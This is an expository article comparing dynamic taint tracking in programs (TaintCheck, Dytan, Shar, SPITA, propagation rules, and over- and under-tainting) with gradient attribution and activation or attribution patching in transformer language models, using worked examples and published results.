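# Dynamic taint tracking compared with gradient attribution and attribution patching

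## What it means to trace an influence through a computation

Dynamic taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a program as it runs. An engineer attaches a taint label to some input, such as the bytes that arrive over a network, and tracking software copies the label onto the values that the program computes from that input. The label marks a value as one that may derive from the input. If it appears on a value that outside data should not influence, such as the address of the next instruction, an attacker may be able to take over the program. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) also lists uses outside security, including debugging and the automatic generation of test inputs.

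Gradient attribution and attribution patching come from research on neural networks. Both use derivatives to estimate how strongly an input or an internal part of a network affects its output. Attribution patching estimates how the output of a transformer language model would change if a single internal value were replaced with the value it takes on a different prompt.

Both techniques trace the influence of a *source*, an input or value, on a *sink*, a chosen point later in the computation. The experiment that would settle whether the source influences the sink is slow, so engineers and researchers use these techniques, which are faster but sometimes wrong.

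### Programs and transformers as chains of operations

A running program is a sequence of small operations on stored values. The values sit in memory, a long row of numbered cells, and in registers, a handful of slots inside the processor. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, reduce this to a toy language. At any moment the state of an execution consists of the list of statements, the contents of memory, the value of each variable, and a counter that points to the next statement. One of their examples has three lines:

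```
x := 2 * get_input()
y := 5 + x
goto y
```

With an input of 20, x becomes 40, y becomes 45, and the program tries to jump to statement 45. If the input is the source and the jump target is the sink, the source influences the sink because whoever supplies the input chooses where the program jumps.

*Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea as a formula. Let a vector $x$ hold every byte of memory and every register. A run is then a composition of functions, $P(x) = P_N(\cdots P_2(P_1(x)))$, where each $P_i$ is one operation on that state. Branches complicate this because, in a statement such as "if n > 3", the value of n determines which operations run next.

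A transformer's forward pass, one run from prompt to output, is a chain of operations on vectors, which here are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. From then on every token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out a rescaling step called layer normalization, a layer does this:

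$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vectors plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to addressable memory that parts of the model read from and write to. Unlike a program storing a value in a memory cell, however, a transformer layer adds to the existing content instead of replacing it.

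The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term, attention, moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{t,u}$ between positions $t$ and $u$ is the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $u$ (multiply matching entries, add up), divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

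$$A_{t,u} = \frac{e^{s_{t,u}}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_{t,v}}}.$$

The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, maps the average back to the width of the stream and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. In left-to-right language models, a mask restricts each position to attending to itself and earlier positions, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

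The $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is one neuron.

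After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers reduce this output to a single number, the *metric*, such as the log probability of the right answer. In a transformer, the sink is usually the metric and the sources are usually *components*, which may be attention heads, query vectors or neurons, commonly at one token position. A component's *activation* is what it computes on a given prompt.

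### The gradient

The function $f(x) = x^2$ equals 9 at $x = 3$. If $x$ increases by 0.01, $f$ increases by 0.0601, about six times as much. As the increase in $x$ shrinks, this ratio approaches 6, which is the derivative, or slope of the curve, at that point. A function of many inputs has a slope for each input, measured with the others held fixed, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Slopes multiply along a chain: if $y$ changes three times as fast as $x$, and $z$ twice as fast as $y$, then $z$ changes six times as fast as $x$. If several routes lead from $x$ to $z$, we multiply the slopes along each route and add the products. Neural-network software applies this rule backwards from the output, and one backward pass gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about twice as much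 compute as a forward pass.

### Path, slope and finite change

"Does the source influence the sink?" can mean three different things.

- **Path:** does a chain of operations lead from the source to the sink, each one using the result of the one before?
- **Slope:** does a tiny change at the source move the sink?
- **Finite change:** does replacing the source's current value with some other given value move the sink?

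A taint label roughly indicates whether a path connects an input to an output, while a gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. An engineer who asks whether an attacker's input can redirect a program, or a researcher who asks whether a neuron matters to an answer, usually wants to know the effect of a finite change. The answers to these three questions can differ even for small functions.

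| Function and change | Path? | Slope? | Finite change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x AND 0, any change of x | yes | no | no |
| y = max(0, x − 5), x from 2 to 9 | yes | no | yes, y goes from 0 to 4 |
| y = x², x from 1 to −1 | yes | yes, slope 2 | no, y is 1 at both points |

AND compares two numbers bit by bit and puts a 1 only where both have a 1, so x AND 0 is always 0. The operation reads x, so there is a path from x to the result, but x never affects the result. Integers have no infinitely small steps, and even the smallest change to x, which is 1, does nothing. A special rule for AND with zero would handle this case, but Ryan and colleagues give one that is harder to catch, which doubles x and then takes the result AND 1. Doubling passes on the influence of x, and AND 1 passes on the influence of its input's last bit, but together they pass on nothing because a doubled number always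 ends in a 0 bit. Inspecting the operations one at a time will not reveal that x has no influence on the result.

The function max(0, x − 5) has zero slope at x = 2, and moving x to 3 or 4 doesn't change the output. Moving x to 9 raises the output to 4. The zero slope is correct at x = 2, but it can't be used to predict what happens beyond 5. For y = x², the slope can lead to the opposite error, predicting a change where there is none. The slope at x = 1 is 2, so a linear estimate is that moving x by −2 will lower y by 4. In fact, y falls to 0 and then rises back to 1.

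A missing path should settle the other two questions, since a value that never reaches the sink cannot change it, but only if "path" includes choices as well as calculations. In an example from Hough and Bell, a program sets q to 0 and then, if y equals 8, sets q to 1. No arithmetic connects y to q, but y determines whether q ends as 1 or 0. This kind of influence is called implicit flow. An implicit flow can also have no effect on the result. For example, a program that uses x to pick an item from a list of identical items gets the same item whatever x is.

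### Changing the source and watching the sink

We can test the finite-change question directly, in both programs and transformers, by changing the source and observing the sink while holding fixed the other inputs and anything else that does not depend on the source. Everything downstream of the source has to be free to respond, or there would be nothing to observe.

Ryan and colleagues ran this test on programs that parse files, treating each input byte as a source and each branch condition as a sink. For every byte they made ten altered files, with the byte set to 0, set to 255, and with each of its eight bits flipped in turn, and checked whether the values at the branch conditions changed. They kept only the runs that followed the same sequence of branches as the original, because neither of the methods under comparison could detect implicit flows. The test can miss an influence because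 it tries at most ten of the 255 other values a byte can take, though Ryan and colleagues report that ten samples were usually enough to trigger a change when a real data flow existed. It also ignores any influence that works by sending the program down a different branch.

Not everyone in the taint-tracking literature defines an error by intervention. Schwartz and colleagues consider a label wrong if the value does not derive from the source, which depends on whether a path connects the two. A label on x AND 0 is arguably correct by that definition but wrong by the intervention test. Hough and Bell call over-tainting ill-defined in general, since the relationships worth tracking differ between applications. The intervention test at least gives a definite answer, and it is the only one of these standards that applies unchanged to a neural network.

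In a transformer the test is *activation patching*. It needs two prompts. On the *clean prompt* the behaviour of interest occurs, and the *contrast prompt* is an altered version that supplies replacement activations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, with "Spain" as the right answer, and a contrast prompt that has Beijing in place of Barcelona. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. Then comes a third run, on the clean prompt again, in which one component receives its activation from the Beijing run while later layers recompute as usual. If the log probability of "Spain" collapses, that component mattered. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the result as

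$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a),$$

where $a$ is the component's clean activation, $\delta$ the difference between its contrast and clean activations, and $M$ the metric as a function of that activation alone. This $\Delta$ is the *patching effect*. Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of $M$ at $a$, and so answers the finite-change question with information about tiny changes.

How much accuracy that substitution loses depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in two systems that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. The correlation between them is 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

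A method can report a source as influential when changing it does not change the sink, which is a false positive, or miss a source when changing it does change the sink, which is a false negative. In taint tracking, these errors are called over-tainting and under-tainting. In an attack detector, they are false alarms and missed attacks.

Transformers need a looser version, because a patching effect is a number rather than a yes or no, and many components will shift the metric slightly. Researchers therefore mostly care about ranking. A false negative is a component with a large patching effect and a small estimate, and a false positive is the reverse. Kramár and colleagues worry far more about false negatives, because researchers can patch the few hundred top-ranked components and discard the false positives, but they will never check a component that the estimate ranks near the bottom.

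The standard has limits. Because it changes one thing at a time, it can miss an influence that has a backup. If y = a OR b and both a and b are 1, changing either one alone leaves y at 1, although changing both turns y to 0. Similarly, later components in a language model can compensate for the one that the researcher patched. The result also depends on the choice of prompts and metric, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, and on the direction of the swap. Nanda prefers to put clean activations into the contrast run, which shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. He considers that much stronger evidence than showing that removing the component does harm. Averaging over many prompt pairs, a common way to reduce noise, can hide a component that responds to a single name.

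People settle for estimates because measuring influence by changing something and rerunning the computation can take too many runs. At ten altered files per byte, a 1,000-byte file requires 10,000 runs, and Ryan and colleagues kept their test files below about 1,000 bytes to make the sampling feasible. Activation patching takes one forward pass per component and prompt pair. Counting each neuron separately at each token position, Kramár and colleagues find 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. At a thousand forward passes per second, which would be very fast for a model of that size, patching all of them would take a month for one prompt pair and more than eight years for a hundred. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. Taint tracking needs one run of the program, though carrying the labels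 along slows it down.

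## How taint labels travel from source to sink

A taint tracker runs a second, simpler computation alongside the program. It stores a label for every value and computes a label for the result of each operation. Schwartz and colleagues, whose 2010 paper gives the usual formal account, replace each value $v$ in their toy language with a pair $\langle v, \tau \rangle$, where $\tau$ is T for a labelled value and F for an unlabelled one. The ordinary rules of the language determine $v$, and the propagation policy determines $\tau$. The labels don't affect the program's results unless a check at a sink stops the run.

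### Marking the sources

Newsome and Song built TaintCheck, one of the first trackers for catching attacks, and described it in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (2005). By default, TaintCheck labels all data from the network, the most likely route for an attack on most programs. Engineers can add other sources, such as particular files. Programs get outside data through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, so TaintCheck inspects every system call and labels the bytes that it writes to memory from these sources. Everything else starts unlabeled, including the constants in the program's own code.

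Dytan (Clause, Li and Orso, 2007) is a configurable tracker that accepts more kinds of source. The user can name a variable, the return value of a function, all keyboard input, one file or one network address as a source, and each source can have its own label. Dytan can also create a new label for every block of incoming data, so that the user can tell from an alarm which block reached the sink.

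### Shadow memory

The labels are stored in *shadow memory*, which has an entry for each location in the program's real memory. TaintCheck has a four-byte entry for every byte, and the registers have entries too. An entry is empty if its byte has no label. Otherwise it points to a record containing the number of the system call that brought the data in, a copy of the data, and a snapshot of the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps track of its unfinished function calls. After an alarm, these records help an engineer reconstruct the attack. An engineer who doesn't need the history can have TaintCheck store a single bit instead.

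Trackers for higher-level languages attach labels to variables and objects. Thakur (2024), in *Dynamic Taint Tracking using Partial Instrumentation for Java Applications*, adds a parallel variable for each variable in a Java program. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Shar, a tracker for JavaScript and Python that has a shadow entry for each property of an object. A label on a user's name therefore doesn't spread to the rest of the user's record.

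To update these entries as a program runs, TaintCheck runs the program inside Valgrind, an emulator that translates each block of machine instructions into a simpler instruction set. TaintCheck inserts its own code before every instruction that moves data or does arithmetic, and Valgrind translates the enlarged block back into machine code. Valgrind caches the result, so it needs to do this only once per block. TaintCheck doesn't need the program's source code, so it also works on commercial software.

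### The rule for each operation

Most trackers start from roughly the same rules.

| Operation | Example | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input from a source | x = read() | a label for that source |
| Constant | 7 | none |
| Copy | y = x | the label of x |
| Arithmetic | z = x + y | the labels of x and y together |
| Load from memory | y = memory[p] | the label of the stored value and, under some policies, that of p |
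| Store to memory | memory[p] = x | the label of x and, under some policies, that of p |
| Overwriting with a constant | x = 7 | none, and x loses any label it had |
| Library call | y = f(x) | set by the function's own instructions or by a written summary |

If labels are single bits, they are combined with a logical OR. Schwartz and colleagues write the arithmetic rule as $P_{\text{binop}}(t_1, t_2) = t_1 \lor t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the labels of the two operands. Their basic policy for memory is $P_{\text{mem}}(t_a, t_v) = t_v$, where $t_a$ is the label of the address and $t_v$ is the label of the value. The version that also propagates taint through addresses uses $t_a \lor t_v$ instead.

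The assignment rule given by Schwartz and colleagues replaces a variable's old label with the label of its new value, so a variable that receives a constant loses its label. This seems to contradict their statement that dynamic taint analysis "only adds taint; it never removes it". But the basic rules have no way to remove a label from a value computed from labelled data, so labels tend to spread as such values feed further computations.

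The rules need care when applied to real machine code because one instruction can do several things. On Intel-type processors, the push instruction copies a register's value onto the stack and subtracts a fixed amount from the stack pointer, the register that marks the top of the stack. The copied value should receive the source register's label, but the stack pointer should not, because its new value doesn't depend on the source register. An addition also sets several status flags, which record facts such as whether the result was zero. Dytan labels these flags because conditional branches read them. TaintCheck leaves them unlabelled because untrusted data routinely influences them in normal use.

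Library functions are easy if the tracker can see inside them. Dytan works on machine code and applies its rules to the libraries' instructions as well as the program's. Shar can't see inside the functions built into a JavaScript engine, so an engineer has to write a summary of each one in a small rule language, Mystra. This rule covers the function that turns text into a data object:

```
rule JsonParse(str):
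    propagate str -> @ret
```

It copies the text's label to the returned object. Other commands create a label, clear one or declare a sink. Some functions need a summary longer than one line. JavaScript's map function, for example, applies the programmer's function to every element of an array. Shar can observe that function but not the loop around it, so the summary passes the elements' labels into the function and collects the labels of what it returns. For files, one rule records a label under the file's name when the program writes the file, and another restores the label when the program reads the file.

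A summary can also be wrong or missing. Zhang and colleagues clear the label on the result of startsWith, which checks whether a text begins with certain characters, because they consider its true-or-false answer not to derive from the text's content. Under the intervention test, the answer does derive from the content, since changing the text can change the answer. They also had no summary that could follow data through an SQL database. When they tested Shar on a two-stage attack against n8n, a workflow automation platform, it followed the attacker's text into the database but lost the label when the program read the text back and ran it as code. Their guarantee that Shar carries every explicit flow it models to the sink therefore holds only if the summaries cover everything the hidden functions do.

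### Checking at the sink

Before every jump, TaintCheck checks whether the target address has a label. In the three-line program from the previous section, x gets its label from the input, y gets the label from x, and the tracker halts the program at "goto y" before it jumps to statement 45. TaintCheck also checks format strings, the templates that specify how C's printf functions print their arguments. An attacker who controls a format string can make the program leak data or write to memory.

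These checks happen when the program uses a value, which may be some time after an attacker has planted it. A common attack overwrites a function's return address, which is where execution continues when the function finishes. TaintCheck raises no alarm until the function returns. Schwartz and colleagues point out that anything the function does before then, such as changing files, still takes effect. Newsome and Song accept the delay because a tool can't always tell that a write is illegitimate when it happens. Checking at use also catches the attack regardless of how the attacker overwrote the address.

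### A six-line example

The next program reads two numbers, does a little arithmetic, looks up an entry in a table and sends two values over the network:

```
a = read()
b = read()
c = a + 3
d = b AND 0
e = table[c]
send(d, e)
```

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 6, and the table holds the program's own constants 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, numbered from 0. The two calls to read are the sources, labeled A and B, and send is the sink. Each row below shows the label a line gives its variable, and earlier variables keep their labels.

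| Line | Value | Labels without address propagation | Labels with address propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = read() | 1 | A | A |
| b = read() | 6 | B | B |
| c = a + 3 | 4 | A | A |
| d = b AND 0 | 0 | B | B |
| e = table[c] | 50 | none | A |
| send(d, e) | sends 0 and 50 | alarm for B | alarm for A and B |

The policies differ only at the table lookup. The number 50 was in the table from the start and has no label. The index c, which selects it, has label A, and that label reaches e only if the policy propagates labels from an address to the value loaded from it.

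We can check both results by changing the inputs. If a is 0 instead of 1, then c is 3 and the program sends 40 instead of 50, so a influences the message. Changing b makes no difference, because d is always 0. Without address propagation, the tracker therefore wrongly reports b and misses a. Address propagation adds a, but b remains as a false positive, because the AND rule combines labels regardless of the 0. An engineer who saw only that some labelled value had reached send would get the same alarm under both policies.

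### Choosing the labels and the policy

A one-bit label takes little memory but doesn't distinguish a from b. Dytan stores a set of labels as a row of bits, one per label, so each extra label takes more memory. It combines two sets with a single OR. Users can replace this union with another function, such as one that merges labels according to a hierarchy. Shar records the history of labels in a graph. Whenever a value receives labels from others, Shar adds a node with links back to the values that contributed. An engineer can follow these links from an alarm to the original input. In the n8n test, the largest graph had 278 nodes.

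Labels can also cover larger or smaller pieces of data. If x is a labelled byte, x AND 1 depends only on the last bit of x, and the other seven bits of the result are always 0. A tracker with one label per byte has to label all eight bits of the result. Yan and Yin, in *SoK*, use one label per bit for the greatest possible precision, so every 32-bit word of data has a 32-bit shadow word. Clause and colleagues, in an initial investigation, found that labels finer than a byte were not worth the overhead.

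Even with bit labels, precision depends on how much of the computation each rule covers. Yan and Yin give the example of multiplying a single unknown bit by 3. The result is binary 00 or 11, so both bits get labels. The labels don't record that the two bits are always equal, so if the program multiplies by 3 again, the tracker has to allow for 01 and 10 as well, and it labels all four bits of the result. A single rule for multiplication by 9 would label only the first and last bits, since the result is either 0000 or 1001.

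The policy must also specify whether branches propagate labels. If they do, the tracker adds a branch condition's labels to everything the program assigns until the branch's paths rejoin. The six-line program has no branches, so its labels are the same either way.

Dytan's users make all these decisions in a configuration file, which lists the sources, switches propagation through branches on or off, and names the sinks and a function to run there. To reproduce TaintCheck's kind of attack detection, Clause and colleagues labelled all network data, switched branch propagation off and checked the target of every jump, call and return. This took them less than an hour, and the resulting tool stopped all 18 attacks in a standard benchmark.

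Clause and colleagues then used Dytan to defend against SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that becomes part of a database command. Their defence labels the program's own fixed strings as trusted, which is nearly the opposite of the label's earlier meaning. Before each command goes to the database, the defence checks that every keyword and operator has the trusted label. On code they had adapted from two web applications, it stopped all 10,640 attacks and blocked none of 2,259 legitimate requests. The work took them less than a day, but they had built Dytan themselves.

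Clause and colleagues also measured how much the settings matter. They labelled the input to the Firefox browser and to gzip, a file compressor, and counted the labelled bytes in memory at the end of each run. With Firefox loading three pages, the fullest policy labelled 2.6 megabytes. Switching off propagation through branches reduced the labelled memory by between 20% and almost 45% across the runs. Leaving out addresses reduced it more, by about 40% to more than 60%. They describe these differences as lost information, but they did not change the inputs to see which bytes would change, so some of the missing labels may have been false positives.

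### What tracking costs

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *AirTaint* that the older tracker libdft inserts 16 instructions to follow one subtraction. Newsome and Song reported that TaintCheck made servers 1.5 to 40 times slower. With Dytan, gzip ran about 30 times slower, or about 50 times slower with branch propagation, and used about 240 times as much memory. Neither TaintCheck nor Dytan was optimised.

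Much of the later work aims to avoid unnecessary label updates. AirTaint computes labels once per basic block (a run of instructions with no branch in the middle) instead of once per instruction. Thakur first analyses a Java program without running it, to find the methods between the sources and the sinks, and adds tracking code only to those. Galea and Kroening's *The Taint Rabbit* keeps the policy adjustable and generates fast paths (shortcuts for common cases) while the program runs.

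Shar's speed comes from working inside the JavaScript engine. Older JavaScript trackers such as NodeMedic rewrite the program's source code before it runs. Zhang and colleagues ran Shar, NodeMedic and its successor NodeMedic-FINE on the same 20 packages. Shar took 1.85 times as long as an untracked run, NodeMedic 50.82 times and NodeMedic-FINE 41.95 times. Part of Shar's slowdown comes from switching off some of the engine's optimisations, which it must do to follow the code. Compared with an engine that has the same optimisations switched off, tracking alone multiplies the time by 1.44. The untracked runs averaged under 80 milliseconds, including process start-up, so the ratios could be different for a program that computes for minutes.

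Another approach is to compute the labels on a second machine. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HardTaint*, cite overheads of 400% to 3,000% for ordinary taint tracking, or 5 to 31 times the normal running time, and 172% to 310% for optimised systems on a common set of benchmarks. In HardTaint, the machine that runs the program uses a tracing feature of Intel processors to record which branches the program takes and a small number of register values. A second machine reconstructs the run from this record and computes the labels. The overhead on the first machine is only about 9%, which doesn't include the second machine's work. The results arrive about 0.58 seconds late, so HardTaint can report an attack soon after it happens but can't stop a dangerous jump the way TaintCheck does.

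## Over-tainting and under-tainting, and how they are repaired

Moving the label computation to a second machine makes a tracker faster but doesn't correct its mistakes, because they come from the propagation policy. Yadegari and Debray describe in *Bit-Level Taint Analysis* how attackers exploit these mistakes. An attacker who wants to take over a program benefits from under-tainting, because an unlabeled address under the attacker's control will pass the check at the jump. A malware author who wants to hide what a program does benefits from over-tainting. If labels cover most of the program, an analyst can't use them to find the instructions that handle the data of interest.

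### Causes of over-tainting

The simplest false positives come from operations that read a value but always give the same result:

```
x = read()
y = x - x
```

The usual arithmetic rule gives y the label of x, although y is 0 whatever x is. The AND with 0 in the previous section's six-line program caused a false positive in the same way. Such operations are common in real code because compilers for Intel-type processors often clear a register by XORing it with itself. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and puts a 1 where they differ. Yan and Yin compared the rules of 19 trackers. Seven, as published, had no exceptions for cases like these, and six had only simple ones, such as removing the label when an instruction XORs a register with itself. That exception does not apply if the program copies x to another register and subtracts the copy, because the instruction then names two different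 registers.

Labels can also be coarser than the data. In the next program, x is a labelled byte and k is one of the program's own constants:

```
w = (x AND 11110000) OR (k AND 00001111)
y = w AND 00001111
```

The first line packs four bits of x and four bits of k into one byte, and the second extracts the bits of k. With one label per byte, w gets the label of x and passes it to y, even though x can't affect y. Yadegari and Debray describe a version that malware authors use on purpose, in which two bytes each hold alternating bits of two variables. Using one label per bit fixes this only if the rule for AND also takes the zeros into account. A rule that simply combines labels would label all eight bits of x AND 11110000, including the four that are always 0.

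Other false positives appear even though every rule is right for its own operation. This is the doubling example from the first section:

```
x1 = x * 2
x2 = x1 AND 1
```

x2 is always 0, but a tracker with one label per byte still labels it. With one label per bit, the result depends on how the compiler doubles x. If it shifts every bit one place to the left, the labels move with the bits, an unlabelled 0 enters on the right, and x2 correctly gets no label. If it computes x + x, a typical addition rule treats the two operands as independent. Since one could then end in 1 and the other in 0, the rule labels the last bit of the sum, and x2 gets a false label.

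Yan and Yin state that if each rule catches every influence in its own operation, the whole chain does too. Precise rules don't guarantee a precise chain, however, because labels don't record how bits are related to each other. Trackers that first translate machine instructions into simpler ones lose precision for the same reason. For example, the ARM instruction BIC computes x AND NOT y. If both operands are the same register, the result is always 0, so a rule for the whole instruction can leave it unlabeled. A tracker that translates BIC into a NOT followed by an AND labels the result.

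Addresses cause over-tainting when a policy passes the label of an index to the value it selects:

```
i = read()
y = limit[i]
```

If the table holds 100 for every user, y is always 100 but still gets the label of i. To avoid this, the tracker would have to compare all the entries that i could select. Yan and Yin left labelled addresses out of their formal checks because such an address could refer to many locations, or even all of memory. Programs reach most local variables through the stack pointer, so under this policy one stray label on the stack pointer spreads to every variable the program loads through it.

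### Causes of under-tainting

As the six-line program showed, a tracker that ignores addresses loses labels at table lookups. This matters for text because the operating system receives each keystroke as a key code and turns it into a character through a series of conversions. Yan and Yin had to propagate labels through addresses to follow what a user typed.

A tracker can also lack a rule for an instruction. Chua, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *One Engine To Serve 'em All* that the descriptions of x86 instructions run to thousands of pages, and that developers usually write rules for the common instructions and leave out floating-point or vector ones. An attacker can use the omitted instructions to remove a taint label from data. Yan and Yin examined the source code of two trackers and found that libdft had no rules for shifts and rotations, and Minemu had none for multiplication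 and division.

A wrong rule can be as harmful as a missing one. In this program x is a labelled byte and y is a two-byte number:

```
x = read_byte()
y = x + 255
```

Suppose a program adds 255 to a labeled one-byte value x and stores the result in a two-byte value y. If x is 0, the upper byte of y is 0. For any other x, the addition carries into the upper byte and makes it 1. Yan and Yin found that libdft's default rule for addition gave each byte of the result only the labels of the operand bytes in the same position. Under that rule, the upper byte of y gets no label, although x determines it.

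Library functions cause similar losses if the tracker can't follow taint through their code and has no summary of what they do. Engineers can write these summaries by hand, and the tracker TaintEraser uses handwritten summaries for functions in the Windows kernel. *Sdft* (2021) notes that this takes too much work for whole standard libraries, and instead builds summaries from a program dependence graph, a map of which statements depend on which others.

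The last cause is implicit flow:

```
if x == 1: y = 10
else: y = 20
```

A policy that ignores branches leaves y unlabelled. If the program used a two-entry table instead, whether y is labelled would depend on the policy for addresses. A tracker can therefore keep or lose a label depending on whether the programmer or the compiler implemented the same choice as a branch or a table lookup.

### Why repairing one error tends to cause the other

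In one of Yan and Yin's tests, a Linux system used table lookups for two purposes as it handled a typed command. Some lookups converted keystrokes into characters. Others used a typed character as an index into a table of function addresses to find the next function to run. The tracker has to pass labels through the conversion lookups to follow the text. But the same rule also labels the function addresses, so a check on jump targets raises a false alarm.

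Under the intervention test, the label on the function address is correct, because a different key can send the program to a different function. The label is a false alarm only for an engineer looking for attacks. Both kinds of lookup use the same sort of instruction, so a rule based only on the instruction has to treat them alike. Turning on address propagation adds influences the engineer wants to follow along with ones he doesn't, and turning it off removes both. Branches pose the same problem, since some reveal the input exactly and others reveal almost nothing about it.

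Security researchers call propagation through addresses *pointer tainting*, and they have disagreed about whether it is usable. Slowinska and Bos (2009) considered it unsuitable for automatically detecting keyloggers and other malware that steals private data. They allowed that it might have some value against attacks that corrupt a program's memory, though not on Intel-type processors. The rebuttal *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) describes their case as one of serious and inherent false positives and false negatives. It argues that many of their objections apply only to malware analysis, and that pointer tainting remains promising for protecting memory. Slowinska and Bos replied the same year in *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless: But We All See the Point of Tainting*.

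The distinction in the rebuttal is reasonable because the two uses have different sinks. A keylogger detector raises an alarm when any untrusted module reads labelled data, so every stray label is a possible false alarm. A memory-corruption detector can check a few kinds of operation and ignore labels elsewhere. This narrower sink reduces false positives, but it doesn't help when a label was lost earlier in the run.

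Yan and Yin later tested their own tracker on keylogger detection. They sent labelled keystrokes into a system infected with one of 117 malware samples from 29 families, and the tracker detected keylogging in all of them. This shows that the labels were still attached when the keystrokes reached the malware. All the samples were known keyloggers, however, so the test didn't measure how often the same check would flag a harmless program, which is the harder part of the objection.

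### Rules that use the values, with proofs

Some repairs avoid the trade-off by giving the rule more information. For AND, the rule can use the operands' values as well as their labels. Write $x$ and $y$ for two bits, $t_x$ and $t_y$ for their labels (1 if labelled, 0 if not), and $t_z$ for the label of the result. The rule is

$$t_z = (t_x \lor t_y) \land (x \lor t_x) \land (y \lor t_y).$$

The result of an AND is labelled if at least one operand is labelled and neither operand is an unlabelled 0. This rule removes the false positive on b AND 0 and, with a matching rule for OR, the false positive on the byte that mixed bits of x and k. It doesn't remove any correct labels.

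To account for carries, the rule for addition adds the operands twice, once with every labelled bit set to 0 and once with every labelled bit set to 1, and labels the bits in which the two sums differ. It also labels every position in which an operand had a label. Yan and Yin write a labelled bit as a question mark. In 011? + 0001, the first number is 6 or 7, so the two sums are 7 and 8, or 0111 and 1000, and all four bits get labels. In 010? + 0001, the sums are 5 and 6, or 0101 and 0110, and only the last two bits get labels.

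These rules come from Memcheck, a tool for finding memory errors. Yan and Yin checked them with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. To look for false negatives, they asked whether an output bit without a label could change when only labelled input bits changed. To look for false positives, they asked whether an output bit could have a label but stay the same for every setting of the labelled inputs. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rule is free of that error.

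Z3 showed that none of the rules missed an influence, in most cases for numbers up to 256 bits long. When checking for false positives, Z3 usually ran out of time above 16 bits. Another solver, MONA, proved that the rules for addition, subtraction and OR had no false positives at any length. The rules for shifts are precise only if the shift amount has no label, and the rules for multiplication still over-taint.

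A proof about a rule doesn't guarantee that an engineer has programmed it correctly. Yan and Yin built the rules into a tracker called SPITA and tested it on more than 600,000 small programs, using a solver to recompute the labels for every instruction. The tests took over 16 days, with 80 running at a time, and revealed mistakes in the code for AND and addition, which calculated the label after the instruction had overwritten one of its operands. In the printed example, one bit had wrongly lost its label.

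They then compared SPITA with TEMU, an established tracker, by typing labelled commands into Windows and Linux. Both trackers passed labels through addresses. These are the labelled bytes in memory after some of the commands:

| Command | TEMU | SPITA |
|---|---|---|
| dir (Windows) | 639 | 207 |
| find (Windows) | 5,684 | 967 |
| ls (Linux) | 34,923 | 350 |
| mkdir (Linux) | 23,766 | 551 |
| cd (Linux) | 301 | 306 |

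Since pointer tainting was on in both, the large differences suggest that imprecise instruction rules cause much of the spread that people blame on pointer tainting. But SPITA also reported 90 labelled jump targets on Linux, where TEMU reported none. A tracker with fewer false positives shouldn't find more labels, so Yan and Yin checked the logs for cd. They didn't finish checking all 90 targets across the commands, but confirmed that many were correct and that TEMU had lost the labels. TEMU therefore over-tainted on some commands while missing real influences, and counting labelled bytes would not have revealed the misses. SPITA's precision also slows execution. On a set of processor benchmarks, SPITA took 285% to 775% longer than the same emulator without tracking.

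### Separate marks for separate bits

Value-based rules still label this result, which is always 0:

```
b = NOT a
c = a AND b
```

When the program reaches the second line, both operands have labels, and nothing in the labels says that b is the opposite of a. Yadegari and Debray add that information. Their algorithm can give every bit of the source its own mark, such as T1, and NOT turns T1 into its complement. If an AND then meets T1 and its complement, the result gets no mark, because one of the bits must be 0. For XOR the algorithm has several cases:

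- if the other bit is a constant 0, the mark stays the same
- if the other bit is a constant 1, the mark becomes its complement
- if both bits have the same mark, or one has the complement of the other's, the result is constant and gets no mark
- if the marks are unrelated, the result gets a new mark.

The new mark doesn't record where it came from, so longer cancellations can still cause false positives. For example, ((a XOR b) XOR a) XOR b is always 0, but the algorithm creates a new mark at each XOR and labels the result.

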